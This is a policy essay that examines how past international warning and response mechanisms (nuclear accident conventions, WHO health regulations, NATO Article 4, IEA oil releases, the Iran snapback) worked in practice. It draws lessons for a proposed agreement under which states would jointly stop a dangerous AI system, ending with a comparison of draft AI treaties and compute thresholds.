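On 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling, and over the next few days the fuel in all three reactors melted.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, told the government at 16:45 that it could no longer be sure of cooling the reactors. The prime minister declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03. That evening the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to evacuate, and a day later it extended the zone to 20 kilometres.

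Japan notified the IAEA on the first day and kept sending updates, which met its basic duty under the Early Notification Convention. The IAEA could pass on the updates and offer help, but it could not check them at the plant without Japan's agreement, and it had no mandate to publish its own forecast of how the accident might develop. On 15 March its Director General, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for more timely and detailed information, and he then flew to Tokyo. IAEA teams began measuring radiation in Japan about a week after the accident.

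Governments and journalists complained more about what followed the first warning than about the warning itself. Japan initially rated the accident 4 on the international seven-point scale, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the same as Chernobyl, on 12 April. TEPCO did not acknowledge until May that fuel had melted. In 2016 it admitted that, by the definition in its own manual, it should have announced a meltdown on 14 March. In early April 2011 it released slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea protested that Japan had not warned it beforehand.

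Critics also faulted the IAEA for repeating Japanese data without explaining how serious the situation was. Amano answered that the agency was not an international safety watchdog and that states were responsible for safety, which accurately described the treaty.

The United States made its own assessment and got an important part of it wrong. On 16 March the head of its nuclear regulator said that a pool of used fuel at reactor 4 had lost all its water, when it still held some, and the US government advised Americans within 80 kilometres to leave. Outside assessments can be quicker and franker, but they are not necessarily more accurate, and separate assessments left foreigners in Japan with conflicting advice.

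In September 2011 the IAEA's members approved an action plan that asked its staff to analyse accidents as they unfold and set out possible scenarios. The plan is not binding, and the staff still depend largely on what the country where the accident happened tells them.

### Ebola, 2014

Ebola is an often fatal disease that spreads through blood and other body fluids. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) identifies the first patient as a two-year-old boy who fell ill in a remote Guinean village on 28 December 2013. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease on 13 March 2014. A French laboratory soon identified it as Ebola, and on 23 March the WHO announced 49 cases and 29 deaths.

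The Director-General did not declare an emergency until 8 August. By then the disease had spread to Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria, and the WHO had counted more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. According to *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, the outbreak met the legal criteria in March, so the five-month delay was unnecessary. The article attributes the hesitation partly to the reaction to swine flu and partly to the WHO's gradual shift from fighting outbreaks to writing guidelines.

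Notification worked reasonably well here, since the cause was known and the affected government had reported it, but assessment failed. The Regulations set no deadline for the determination, so the months of delay were lawful. Even when an agreement gives one official the sole power to declare an emergency, the declaration can be delayed for months if that official has reasons to wait.

Another six weeks passed before the UN General Assembly welcomed a special mission to coordinate the response, on 19 September. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people. *A Critical Appraisal* reports that the later inquiries were all critical, and that some held that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response could have prevented most of the deaths. That estimate covers health care in the three countries as well as the declaration, and nobody has worked out how many lives an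 earlier declaration alone would have saved.

### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from used nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to harm anyone where they were measured, but the cloud was so wide that the original release must have been large. No state sent a notification of the release.

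Scientists therefore had to work backwards from the measurements. The main result is *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), by a group led by Olivier Masson of the French institute for radiological protection. About 70 experts contributed, with more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*.

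The Romanian stations were the most useful because they take readings several times a day, while most others in Europe take them weekly. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, they recorded a short plume moving westward across the country between 29 September and 3 October. Four places within 20 kilometres of Mayak, a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, had high concentrations in the last week of September. The study named Mayak as the most likely source.

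Russia denied it, and Gizmodo reports that Russian officials pointed to a lack of radioactive soil samples around the plant. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on the study, noted that neither Mayak nor any other Russian nuclear site had reported an incident. An earlier inquiry, cited by World Nuclear News, had not found enough information to trace the release to any of the suspected activities.

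The Early Notification Convention was of little help to other governments, because it lets the state where an accident happens judge whether a release matters for safety abroad. Since the ruthenium was harmless by the time it reached Romania, the government responsible could argue that it had nothing to report. The IAEA could do little more than collect readings from its members.

This case was unusually favourable for outside investigators because the substance was rare, the network of instruments was dense, and physicists could reconstruct the winds. The investigators identified a probable source region within weeks and published their full evidence after 22 months, but their findings did not oblige anyone to act. Host states that wanted to stop an AI system on similar evidence would need an agreement under which a finding by other members counts even if the accused government rejects it.

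### Did governments report outbreaks faster?

Single cases cannot show whether the 2005 Regulations made reporting quicker. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) covers 347 outbreaks from the WHO's public notices, and uses news-monitoring services and medical literature to date when each one began, when it was discovered and when the public heard of it. Half of the outbreaks took more than 20 days to discover, and half took more than 32 days to become public.

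They then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the Regulations took effect. After that date, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day. The paper describes this as an 84% reduction in delay, but the average delay falls by only about 46% if the daily chance of discovery is constant. The time until the public heard improved much less, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

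The Regulations may have contributed little even to the faster discovery. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the test using other years as the dividing line, the improvement was greatest for 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. SARS had frightened governments in 2003, and internet monitoring was spreading anyway. The sample also leaves out any outbreak that a government hid entirely from the WHO.

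Other studies reached slightly different results. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) found that government sources became faster at reporting outbreaks publicly. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* measured how far official WHO reports lagged behind ProMED-mail, an email service run by disease specialists. The gap narrowed with the adoption of the 2005 Regulations and was linked to civil liberties and human development, though the researchers warn that a sharp drop in 2003 may have distorted the result.

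*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* covers 296 outbreaks between 2017 and 2019. Over those three years, governments detected outbreaks faster but took longer to notify the WHO. Better laboratories and training speed up detection but evidently do not speed up notification by themselves.

### Why governments keep quiet

A government may report an outbreak late because it has not detected it, or because it fears how other countries will respond. *Concealing Disease* tried to separate the two explanations using data on reporting times from 1996 to 2014. It found that unwillingness, as well as lack of capacity, delayed reports, and concluded that better surveillance may not be enough unless governments also have less to lose by reporting.

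Data from Kluberg and colleagues also provide weak evidence that authoritarian governments found outbreaks quickly and then withheld the news. In the least democratic group of countries, the typical outbreak was discovered after 10 days but became public only after about 32, compared with 17 and 23 days in the most democratic group. The evidence is weak because many of the quick discoveries may come from East Asia, where detection was generally fastest, and the researchers themselves saw no noteworthy trend across levels of democracy.

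The clearest evidence that incentives affect reporting comes from meningitis. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examined reports of the disease from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak associated with the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, travellers faced stricter vaccination requirements, and governments reported less meningitis. Reporting rose again once it could bring a country vaccines. Clinics had changed little, but governments reported more or less depending on what they expected to happen next. An AI agreement could apply this by offering technical help, and perhaps protection from penalties, to a state that reports a dangerous system early.

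### Ignoring the WHO's advice

The fear of trade and travel bans is realistic. In 2009 the WHO advised against such restrictions, and 47 states imposed them anyway. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argues in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016) that they did so for political cover at home. A border measure shows voters that the government is acting, whether or not it stops the virus.

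In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) tracked when governments restricted travel during the Ebola outbreak. More than 40 countries restricted travel from the affected region against the WHO's advice, but only two did so before the declaration of 8 August. Almost half acted within about two weeks after it, and the pattern held when she controlled for the severity of the outbreak and the amount of media coverage. The declaration seems to have prompted the barriers it was meant to discourage. The WHO could have published the names of the countries concerned but did not do so in either emergency, which Worsnop attributes to its dependence on members for money and cooperation.

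Rhymer and Speare counted differently, searching government, travel and news websites and writing to embassies in March and April 2015. They found usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations. Of these, 58 (31%) imposed restrictions. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 required quarantine, medical certificates or similar conditions. The 58 included Australia and Canada, which had ample resources to follow the advice. Some of the measures made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a certificate that the traveller was free of Ebola, although symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear and early tests can miss an infection.

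The other 69% followed the advice, but most of them only had to keep their borders open. Even this rate would be far too low for a coordinated shutdown. If each of five host states had a 69% chance of carrying out a recommended shutdown, independently of the others, the chance of all five doing so would be about 16%. Governments influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But turning off valuable computers is harder than leaving an airport open, so each state's chance of complying would probably be below 69%.

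### Covid-19: thirty days to a declaration

On 30 December 2019 the health authorities of Wuhan, in central China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about cases of pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported one of the notices the next morning. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes three routes by which the news reached the WHO on 31 December, although China's government had not notified the organisation. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed a question, monitoring software picked up a translation of the article on ProMED, and the WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from Wuhan.

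The WHO's regional office asked for information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases. On 5 January the WHO alerted all governments. The clause that lets the WHO act on unofficial reports had worked within a week, whereas in 2002 China had taken 87 days to report SARS.

Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in health law, told BBC News (2021) that China's failure to report was a clear violation of the Regulations. Whether he is right depends on when officials in Beijing knew enough. If the 72 hours for assessment and notification began on 31 December, the briefing of 3 January came just in time, provided it counts as a notification. But laboratories had already found signs of a new SARS-like coronavirus in the last days of December, and SARS itself is always notifiable.

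Information about the virus then came out gradually. Chinese researchers sequenced almost the whole genome on 2 January 2020, but it became public only on the 11th. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on the 13th. WHO staff reached Wuhan on the 20th, the day Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was passing between people. Until then, the WHO had warned that such transmission was possible but reported no definitive evidence of it.

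According to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), the committee met for four and a half hours on 22 January and another three the next day. By then China had confirmed 557 cases. The members expressed "divergent views", and the committee advised that there was no emergency of international concern. Some members thought it was too early to declare one when the only choice was between an emergency and none, and the committee suggested creating an intermediate level. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared an emergency anyway, but he followed the advice.

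He then travelled to Beijing and reconvened the committee on 30 January. It met for five hours and this time recommended a declaration, which he made that evening. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases, according to WHO (2020), nearly fourteen times as many as a week earlier, though part of the increase came from more testing. There were 83 cases in 18 other countries. The committee had met for less than 13 hours over those eight days, and the delay came from the week between the meetings, for which the Regulations set no limit.

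### The lost month

The World Health Assembly asked for an independent review, and the Panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported to it in May 2021. It concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It also thought the WHO should have told countries to assume from the start that a new respiratory virus could spread between people, instead of waiting for proof. It blamed the Regulations as much as the officials, because their rules on confidentiality and verification "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". The formal procedure took a month, although online monitoring had spread the news in a day.

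This judgement is easier in hindsight. The Panel's companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), warns against calling decisions obvious when officials had to make them in great uncertainty. The committee's experts had the same figures on 22 January and were split.

Others think the main delay came after the declaration, and much of their evidence comes from the Panel. When the committee recommended the declaration, it said countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted distancing. Only a minority of governments took comprehensive measures. Many others waited until March, when infections were widespread or hospitals were filling up. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and thought that governments had not understood the threat or had found it cheaper to wait and see. Chatham House reported in 2020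 that the WHO's former legal counsel doubted whether such declarations prompt governments to act.

The dates support this reply. Even on the Panel's view, the committee's disagreement delayed the declaration by eight days, from 22 to 30 January. Another 41 days passed before the WHO began to call Covid-19 a pandemic, on 11 March. Declaring an emergency on 22 January would probably have changed little in countries that ignored the declaration on 30 January.

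But the alarm's design may have contributed to the inaction. Few people knew what a public health emergency of international concern was, although it was the WHO's strongest warning. The word "pandemic" was not in the Regulations at the time and had no legal effect under them, yet many governments acted only after the WHO used it. They may have responded to the word, or to the fact that 114 countries now had cases. Because the two coincided, it is unclear from the record which prompted them to act.

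Governments moved fastest on travel. Many evidently found it easier to restrict foreigners than their own citizens. On 30 January the committee had recommended no travel restrictions, but *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites a count of 174 countries, territories and areas with restrictions by 23 March. This count cannot be compared directly with the 47 states of 2009 or the 58 of the Ebola outbreak, because it includes every kind of restriction and does not show which went beyond the WHO's advice. Legal scholars disagree about whether the closures broke the Regulations.

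Some governments acted before any declaration. By 1 January Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen arriving travellers. The Panel compared 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and acted before they were certain did much better than those that waited. It also found that several had learned from SARS. It chose the 28 partly by their death rates, so the comparison cannot prove that speed made the difference. Formal measures of readiness had predicted little about how countries would do. The United States, for example, had the highest overall score on an international index of health security before the pandemic.

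In a coordinated shutdown, a host state that behaved like most governments in February 2020 would keep the AI system running until it did visible damage at home. Reaching a determination eight days sooner would not help unless the agreement also obliged the state to act.

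## 2022–2026: Ukraine, revised health rules and the Iran snapback

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 brought three of the older agreements into use within a week. NATO members consulted under Article 4 on the first day, and Ukraine told the IAEA that it had lost control of the Chernobyl site. On 1 March, International Energy Agency members agreed to release oil from their reserves.

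### Article 4 since February 2022

NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4* lists nine formal consultations since 1949, three of them since the invasion. Eight eastern allies asked for the first. Poland asked for the second on 10 September 2025, after Russian drones crossed its border. Estonia asked for the third, held on 23 September 2025, four days after three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in its airspace.

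Within hours of the 2022 consultation, the Council activated defence plans at the request of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, which allowed him to start moving troops east. But American intelligence had been predicting the invasion for months, so the speed is weak evidence of how the allies would handle a surprise.

In 2026 the allies met at least twice about Russian incursions without invoking Article 4. On 12 August they discussed violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, according to NATO (2026). Großwald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations Evidence* (2026), from a small outlet on European defence, notes that no ally had invoked the article and that the meeting produced no new aircraft, sensors or rules for opening fire. On 20 November Russian missiles came down in south-eastern Poland. Poland meant to invoke Article 4 but settled for an emergency session three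 days later, according to Kommersant's *Rapporteur*, which cites the newsletter of that name.

The newsletter's sources said that the Secretary General's office had asked governments to hold back from invoking Article 4, because frequent use would make it meaningless. Nakanune.ru's *В НАТО недовольны постоянным задействованием статьи 4 устава альянса* (2026) adds that a formal consultation commits the alliance to proposing a solution or making an official statement. The treaty requires neither, but governments evidently expect one. Giedrimas Jeglinskas, a Lithuanian member of parliament and former NATO official, had already made a similar complaint in Fox News' *Concerns grow over Russian incursions into NATO airspace*. He said that allies could invoke the article every week, but would only look weaker if nothing followed.

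Invoking the duty to consult has therefore become politically harder. Allies can avoid this by calling an ordinary emergency meeting, which NATO can arrange easily because every ally keeps a permanent delegation at its headquarters. States that host an AI system have no equivalent headquarters.

### The night of 9–10 September 2025

The Polish drone incident shows how much faster standing authority works than consultation. Prime Minister Donald Tusk gave parliament most of the incident's timings the next morning, and LaPresse (2025) and the Polish government's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025) report them.

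| Polish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September, 22:06 | The Polish army sees the first signs of a massive Russian attack on Ukraine |
| about 23:30 | The first drone enters Polish airspace |
| 10 September, about 06:30 | The last recorded violation |
| 06:45 | Allied forces down the last of three confirmed drones |
| about 10:17 | Tusk is speaking in parliament, where he announces the Article 4 request |

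The time of the speech comes from a live log by 300Polityka (2025). The Council discussed Poland's request the same morning, after the shooting had ended. It met so quickly partly by luck, because the consultation was part of a regular ambassadors' meeting, according to the Associated Press' *What NATO’s Article 4 talks mean after Russian drones entered Polish airspace* (2025).

NATO announced that Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off, supported by an Italian radar aircraft, a NATO tanker and German Patriot batteries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Dutch jets had been in Poland for only nine days, on a NATO air-policing rotation. Without that deployment, permission to fire would have been less useful. Most of the drones still got through and crashed by themselves. Tusk first counted 19 violations, and *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives a later figure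 of 21 drones.

Under NATO's February 2025 air and missile defence policy, governments permanently assign their authority to defend the allies to NATO, so the pilots could fire without a Council meeting. But governments can still attach conditions to the use of their aircraft, according to *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes* (Jozwiak, 2025). For example, someone in Rome might have to approve a commander's request for Italian jets to shoot down drones over Poland. A senior military official told Defense One (2025) that some allies had legal limits and others needed political approval first.

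Officials also told Jozwiak that pilots get clearance to fire on a drone much more easily than on a crewed jet. In the Estonian case, Swedish, Finnish and Italian aircraft escorted the intruders out, and nobody fired. Secretary General Mark Rutte told the press that commanders weigh intent, weapons and danger to people on the ground as events unfold, according to NATO's transcript. The allies have therefore delegated the judgement to commanders, who can decide not to act.

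Governments have since delegated more authority to the military. On 25 September 2025 Romania's defence minister announced that mission commanders could order the downing of drones and military aircraft that violated its airspace. According to Romania Insider's *Mission commander to decide on downing intruding military drones*, the minister would still decide whether to down unidentified civilian aircraft. At the Ankara summit of July 2026, the NATO allies agreed to turn the Baltic air-policing mission into an air-defence mission. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes a chain of authority that runs from the Supreme Allied Commander through an operations centre in Germany to the pilot. Estonia's defence minister claimed that no restrictions now kept the pilot from "pressing the button".

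The missiles of 20 November 2026 tested the new arrangement. According to Proto Thema's *Επικίνδυνη κλιμάκωση*, the operations centre had cleared a Swedish pilot to fire once the pilot identified the target. In very bad weather the pilot could not identify it by eye or with the aircraft's instruments and did not shoot, so the missile got through. An operator with standing orders to stop a dangerous AI system could have the same trouble identifying it if several similar systems were running in one data center.

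Poland then asked its allies to consider destroying approaching missiles over Ukraine, before they reached NATO territory, but the alliance had no agreed rule for doing so. In the Associated Press' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026), Rutte said there was "no consensus", and collective action looked unlikely twelve days after the incident. The commander could take smaller measures without a vote, and by 23 November he had authorised a surveillance aircraft for Poland, according to a NATO statement in Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026).

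### The regional defence plans of 2023

The allies have delegated less on land. At the Vilnius summit in July 2023 they approved three regional defence plans, one for the Atlantic and the far north, one for central Europe from the Baltic to the Alps, and one for the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Turkey had delayed approval for some weeks over place names, including references to Cyprus. The plans are secret, but it is publicly known that they match particular forces to particular areas so that units can train where they would fight.

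Under a related force model agreed in 2022, governments aim to have more than 100,000 troops available within 10 days and about 200,000 more within 30. The Supreme Allied Commander can plan with these forces, exercise them and raise their readiness, within limits that governments have set. As far as outsiders can tell, the Council must still agree to activate a plan, and each government must hand over its own troops. The plans save the days or weeks that allies would otherwise spend working out which forces go where, but the decision to fight remains with each government, as it has since 1949.

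### Oil reserves in 2022 and 2026

The oil importers in the IEA also decided case by case, under the flexible procedure that had displaced the 7% trigger of 1974. They took two collective decisions in 2022 and another in March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran had nearly stopped tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

| Shock | Decision to release stocks | Days | Barrels |
|---|---|---|---|
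| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 | about 63 million |
| The same | 1 April 2022 | 36 | 120 million |
| War with Iran, 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 | 400 million |

In 1979 the IEA took more than two months after Iran's exports stopped to agree on a vague target for cutting demand. By 2022 every member with an obligation to hold reserves had them, the IEA's staff had standing data to work from, and members could act before a physical shortage arrived. Russian oil was still flowing when they made their first decision that year.

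Countries take weeks or months to carry out such a decision, because they draw down their stocks gradually. The United States supplied half of the second release of 2022 as part of a larger sale of its own, so the release depended heavily on one willing government. An AI shutdown would lack two advantages of an oil release, which is popular with drivers at home and is not undone when one government contributes less than its share.

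### Who reports an accident at an occupied plant?

The nuclear accident conventions assume that the government responsible for a reactor also controls it. Russian troops held the Chernobyl site from 24 February until the end of March 2022. On 4 March they seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. Ukrainian staff kept working there under Russian command, and the Ukrainian regulator soon complained that it could no longer reach the staff reliably.

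The Early Notification Convention covers accidents at facilities of a state or of companies "under its jurisdiction or control". Ukraine has jurisdiction over the Zaporizhzhia plant, but Russia controls it, and in October 2022 Vladimir Putin decreed that it was Russian federal property. Both countries are parties to the convention, so there is a reasonable argument that both would have to send a warning. The American expert of 1986 had wanted to avoid this kind of shared duty.

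The convention contains no rule for choosing between Russia and Ukraine. The UN General Assembly called in 2024 for Russia to return the plant, and most governments regard Ukraine as the state legally responsible, but Russia has the control room readings and the regulator in Kyiv does not. If Russia sent a notification that described the plant as Russian, Ukraine and many other states could not accept it without conceding that claim. The IAEA would have to pass on the facts without endorsing the claim.

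In practice the agency has relied on its own staff. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, took a team to Zaporizhzhia on 1 September 2022, and inspectors have been stationed there in rotation since. They report shelling, drone strikes and power cuts, and the agency publishes much of what they see. When a drone hit the protective arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor early on 14 February 2025, IAEA staff there heard the explosion and the agency announced it that morning. In September 2025 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its outside power supply for the tenth time in the war. Diesel generators powered the fuel's cooling systems for a month until crews repaired the lines during a local ceasefire that the IAEA had helped to arrange.

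This is far better information than anyone outside the Soviet Union had in 1986, but the conventions account for little of it. The inspectors are there because Ukraine invited them and Russia tolerates them, and they have repeatedly reported being unable to enter parts of the site. The war has not caused a release that endangered another country, so nobody has had to settle who must give notice of one. The reactors stopped producing electricity in September 2022, and their fuel has been cooling since.

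Assistance has worked more conventionally. Ukraine asked for equipment, and the IAEA organised well over a hundred deliveries of generators, vehicles, radiation monitors and medical supplies, funded mostly by other governments.

An AI agreement would raise questions of jurisdiction and control even in peacetime. A company from one country may own a model that runs in a second country, in a data center owned by a company from a third. Unless the agreement names one government that must warn the others, each of the three governments could have a plausible reason to leave the warning to another.

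### Rehearsing a nuclear accident

The IAEA tests the conventions with exercises of three sizes. The smallest check whether the contact points answer, and in the medium-sized ones participants practise using the forms and procedures. The largest, ConvEx-3, is held every three to five years and simulates a severe accident.

Romania hosted the latest exercise on 24 and 25 June 2025. The scenario was a serious accident that released radioactive material at its Cernavodă power plant on the Danube. More than 75 countries and ten international organisations took part over about 36 hours. Romania had to warn the others and keep them informed, while they decided what to tell their citizens and whether to offer help. Bulgaria and Moldova worked out protective measures with Romania. Iran had asked the drafters to encourage this kind of joint planning in 1986, without success. The organisers also added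 a security threat and simulated social media posts.

The agency judged the regional cooperation a success and collected participants' evaluations to improve its procedures. Its public announcements gave many details about who took part, but not how long each country took to answer a message or choose its measures. The exercise is therefore evidence that the network functions and that most governments take it seriously, but it provides no figures for the notification or assessment interval.

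The exercise also left out concealment, the hardest part of Chernobyl, because Romania had agreed months earlier to play a government that reports its accident at once. An exercise could test concealment by privately telling some participants to delay their reports and letting the others find out from their own instruments. That would be awkward for diplomats but more informative.

### A second alarm for pandemics

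In 2022 the WHO's Director-General, Tedros, for the first time declared an international emergency against his expert committee's advice. The emergency was over mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, and nine committee members opposed declaring it while six were in favour. He declared it on 23 July, 77 days after Britain reported the outbreak's first case to the WHO. In 2024 he declared a second mpox emergency on the day the committee met.

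On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an emergency that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further conditions:

- the disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or probably will;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or probably will;
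- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or probably will;
- it requires rapid and closely coordinated international action across the whole of government and society.

The Director-General decides on both levels through the same procedure and could declare both on the same day. The change adds the word "pandemic", which many governments had waited for in 2020, to the Regulations. Negotiators discussed a lower level of alarm, which the Covid-19 committee had suggested, but dropped it. They also set no deadline for the Director-General's determination.

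An earlier change to the health rules sped up later amendments by cutting the time for rejecting them from 18 months to 10 and the wait before they take effect from 24 months to 12. The 2024 amendments therefore entered into force on 19 September 2025, a year after the official notice. Four countries, including New Zealand and the Netherlands, had opted out of the shorter periods and kept the old ones.

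The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. Its health department claimed that the new rules would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, although the WHO's recommendations remained non-binding. Italy also rejected the amendments. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Most countries became bound through tacit acceptance, without signing anything new, but a country as large as the United States could still opt out by objecting before the deadline.

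### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States took no part. Governments promise in the treaty to improve surveillance, share technology and keep supply chains open, and the text states that the WHO may not order lockdowns or vaccination.

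Its most concrete promise depends on an annex about sharing pathogens and their benefits. Countries would quickly send samples and genetic data to a common system. In return, drug companies that joined the system would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they were producing during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The Director-General's finding of an emergency would thus trigger the supply of fixed shares of goods, as a 7% loss of oil supply was supposed to trigger oil sharing.

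After more than three years of negotiation, governments could not agree on the details of the exchange that was supposed to make countries report new pathogens willingly. They adopted the rest of the treaty, left the exchange to an annex, and gave themselves until the Assembly of May 2026 to write it. That spring they were still arguing about how far to bind companies by contract and what users of the genetic data would owe. Countries cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex. The treaty will then take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it.

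Countries can hold joint exercises without a treaty. On 2 and 3 April 2025 the WHO ran Exercise Polaris, in which 15 countries responded to a fictional virus. More than 350 specialists took part, with support from over 20 health agencies and other organisations. Each country used its own emergency structure and practised sharing information, aligning its policies with the others and sending staff where they were short. The WHO has since repeated the exercise. The first round tested a new framework for a global corps of health emergency workers, so it mostly covered how to carry out a response, not how to decide when to raise the alarm.

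### The Iran snapback

The strongest device in any of these agreements was in Security Council Resolution 2231 of July 2015. Iran had agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the Council lifted its sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a normal resolution to do so.

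The resolution therefore turned the vote around in four steps:

1. A participant in the nuclear deal notifies the Council that Iran is significantly failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Passing that resolution takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.
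4. If it does not pass, the old sanctions return automatically at the end of the 30 days.

Iran's supporters cannot use a veto to stop the snapback, because the only resolution they could veto is the one that would help Iran. If the complaining state is a permanent member, it can veto that resolution itself, so its complaint alone is enough to restore the sanctions.

The first attempt to trigger the snapback failed. In August 2020 the United States notified the Security Council, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant in the nuclear deal, although it had left two years earlier. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president declined to proceed, and almost everybody ignored the American claim that the sanctions had returned. The resolution was clear about the vote but not about whether a state that had left the deal could start the process.

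Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored full access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The talks failed. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, by nine votes to four with two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on schedule at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

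After the complaint, the decision therefore took exactly as long as the text allowed. But Iran had begun to exceed its limits in 2019, and the three governments had held back for six years because they hoped for a settlement and feared that Iran would abandon the deal completely. A reverse vote limits how long opponents can delay, but the governments entitled to start it can still wait as long as they like.

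Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the notification was void because the three European governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal first. In October, they and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on the 18th and that the Council had no further role in the matter. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days of the deadline. Russia and China said they had no obligation to apply any sanctions, and they opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had monitored compliance.

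The reverse vote had prevented Russia and China from blocking the decision, but each country still had to carry it out on its own territory. Sanctions can still hurt Iran even if Russia and China don't enforce them. But if either were a host state in a coordinated shutdown and rejected the decision in the same way, the AI system would keep running there.

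## 2023–2026: draft AI agreements with triggers

No governments have yet concluded a standing agreement that sets out when host states should stop an AI system. Researchers have proposed several since 2023. The proposals differ in who decides, what triggers the decision, and what follows from it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning every AI system trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. In September 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies together. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a treaty that would pause development if AI safety institutes, the government bodies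 that test advanced models, found the risks unacceptable.

The longest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, until it can be done safely.

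| Proposal | Who makes the determination | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Each state for itself | A system above 10^24 training operations, or any human-level AI | The state must prohibit it |
| Venice statement, 2024 | National safety authorities, working through a new international body | "Tripwires" that governments would still have to define | Contingency plans that they would still have to write |
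| Conditional treaty, 2025 | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits that find unacceptable risk | The network can pause development |
| Superintelligence agreement, 2025 | The state that discovers the violation, or an international technical body | A training run above 10^24 operations, or worrying behaviour in a smaller monitored run | The state must halt the large run; the body can order a pause in the smaller one |

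### Computation as the trigger

Miotti and the California group both set the limit at 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations used to train a system. Officials can estimate a system's total from the number of chips and how long they ran, so they do not have to agree on how dangerous the system is. Several models had passed the limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about five times.

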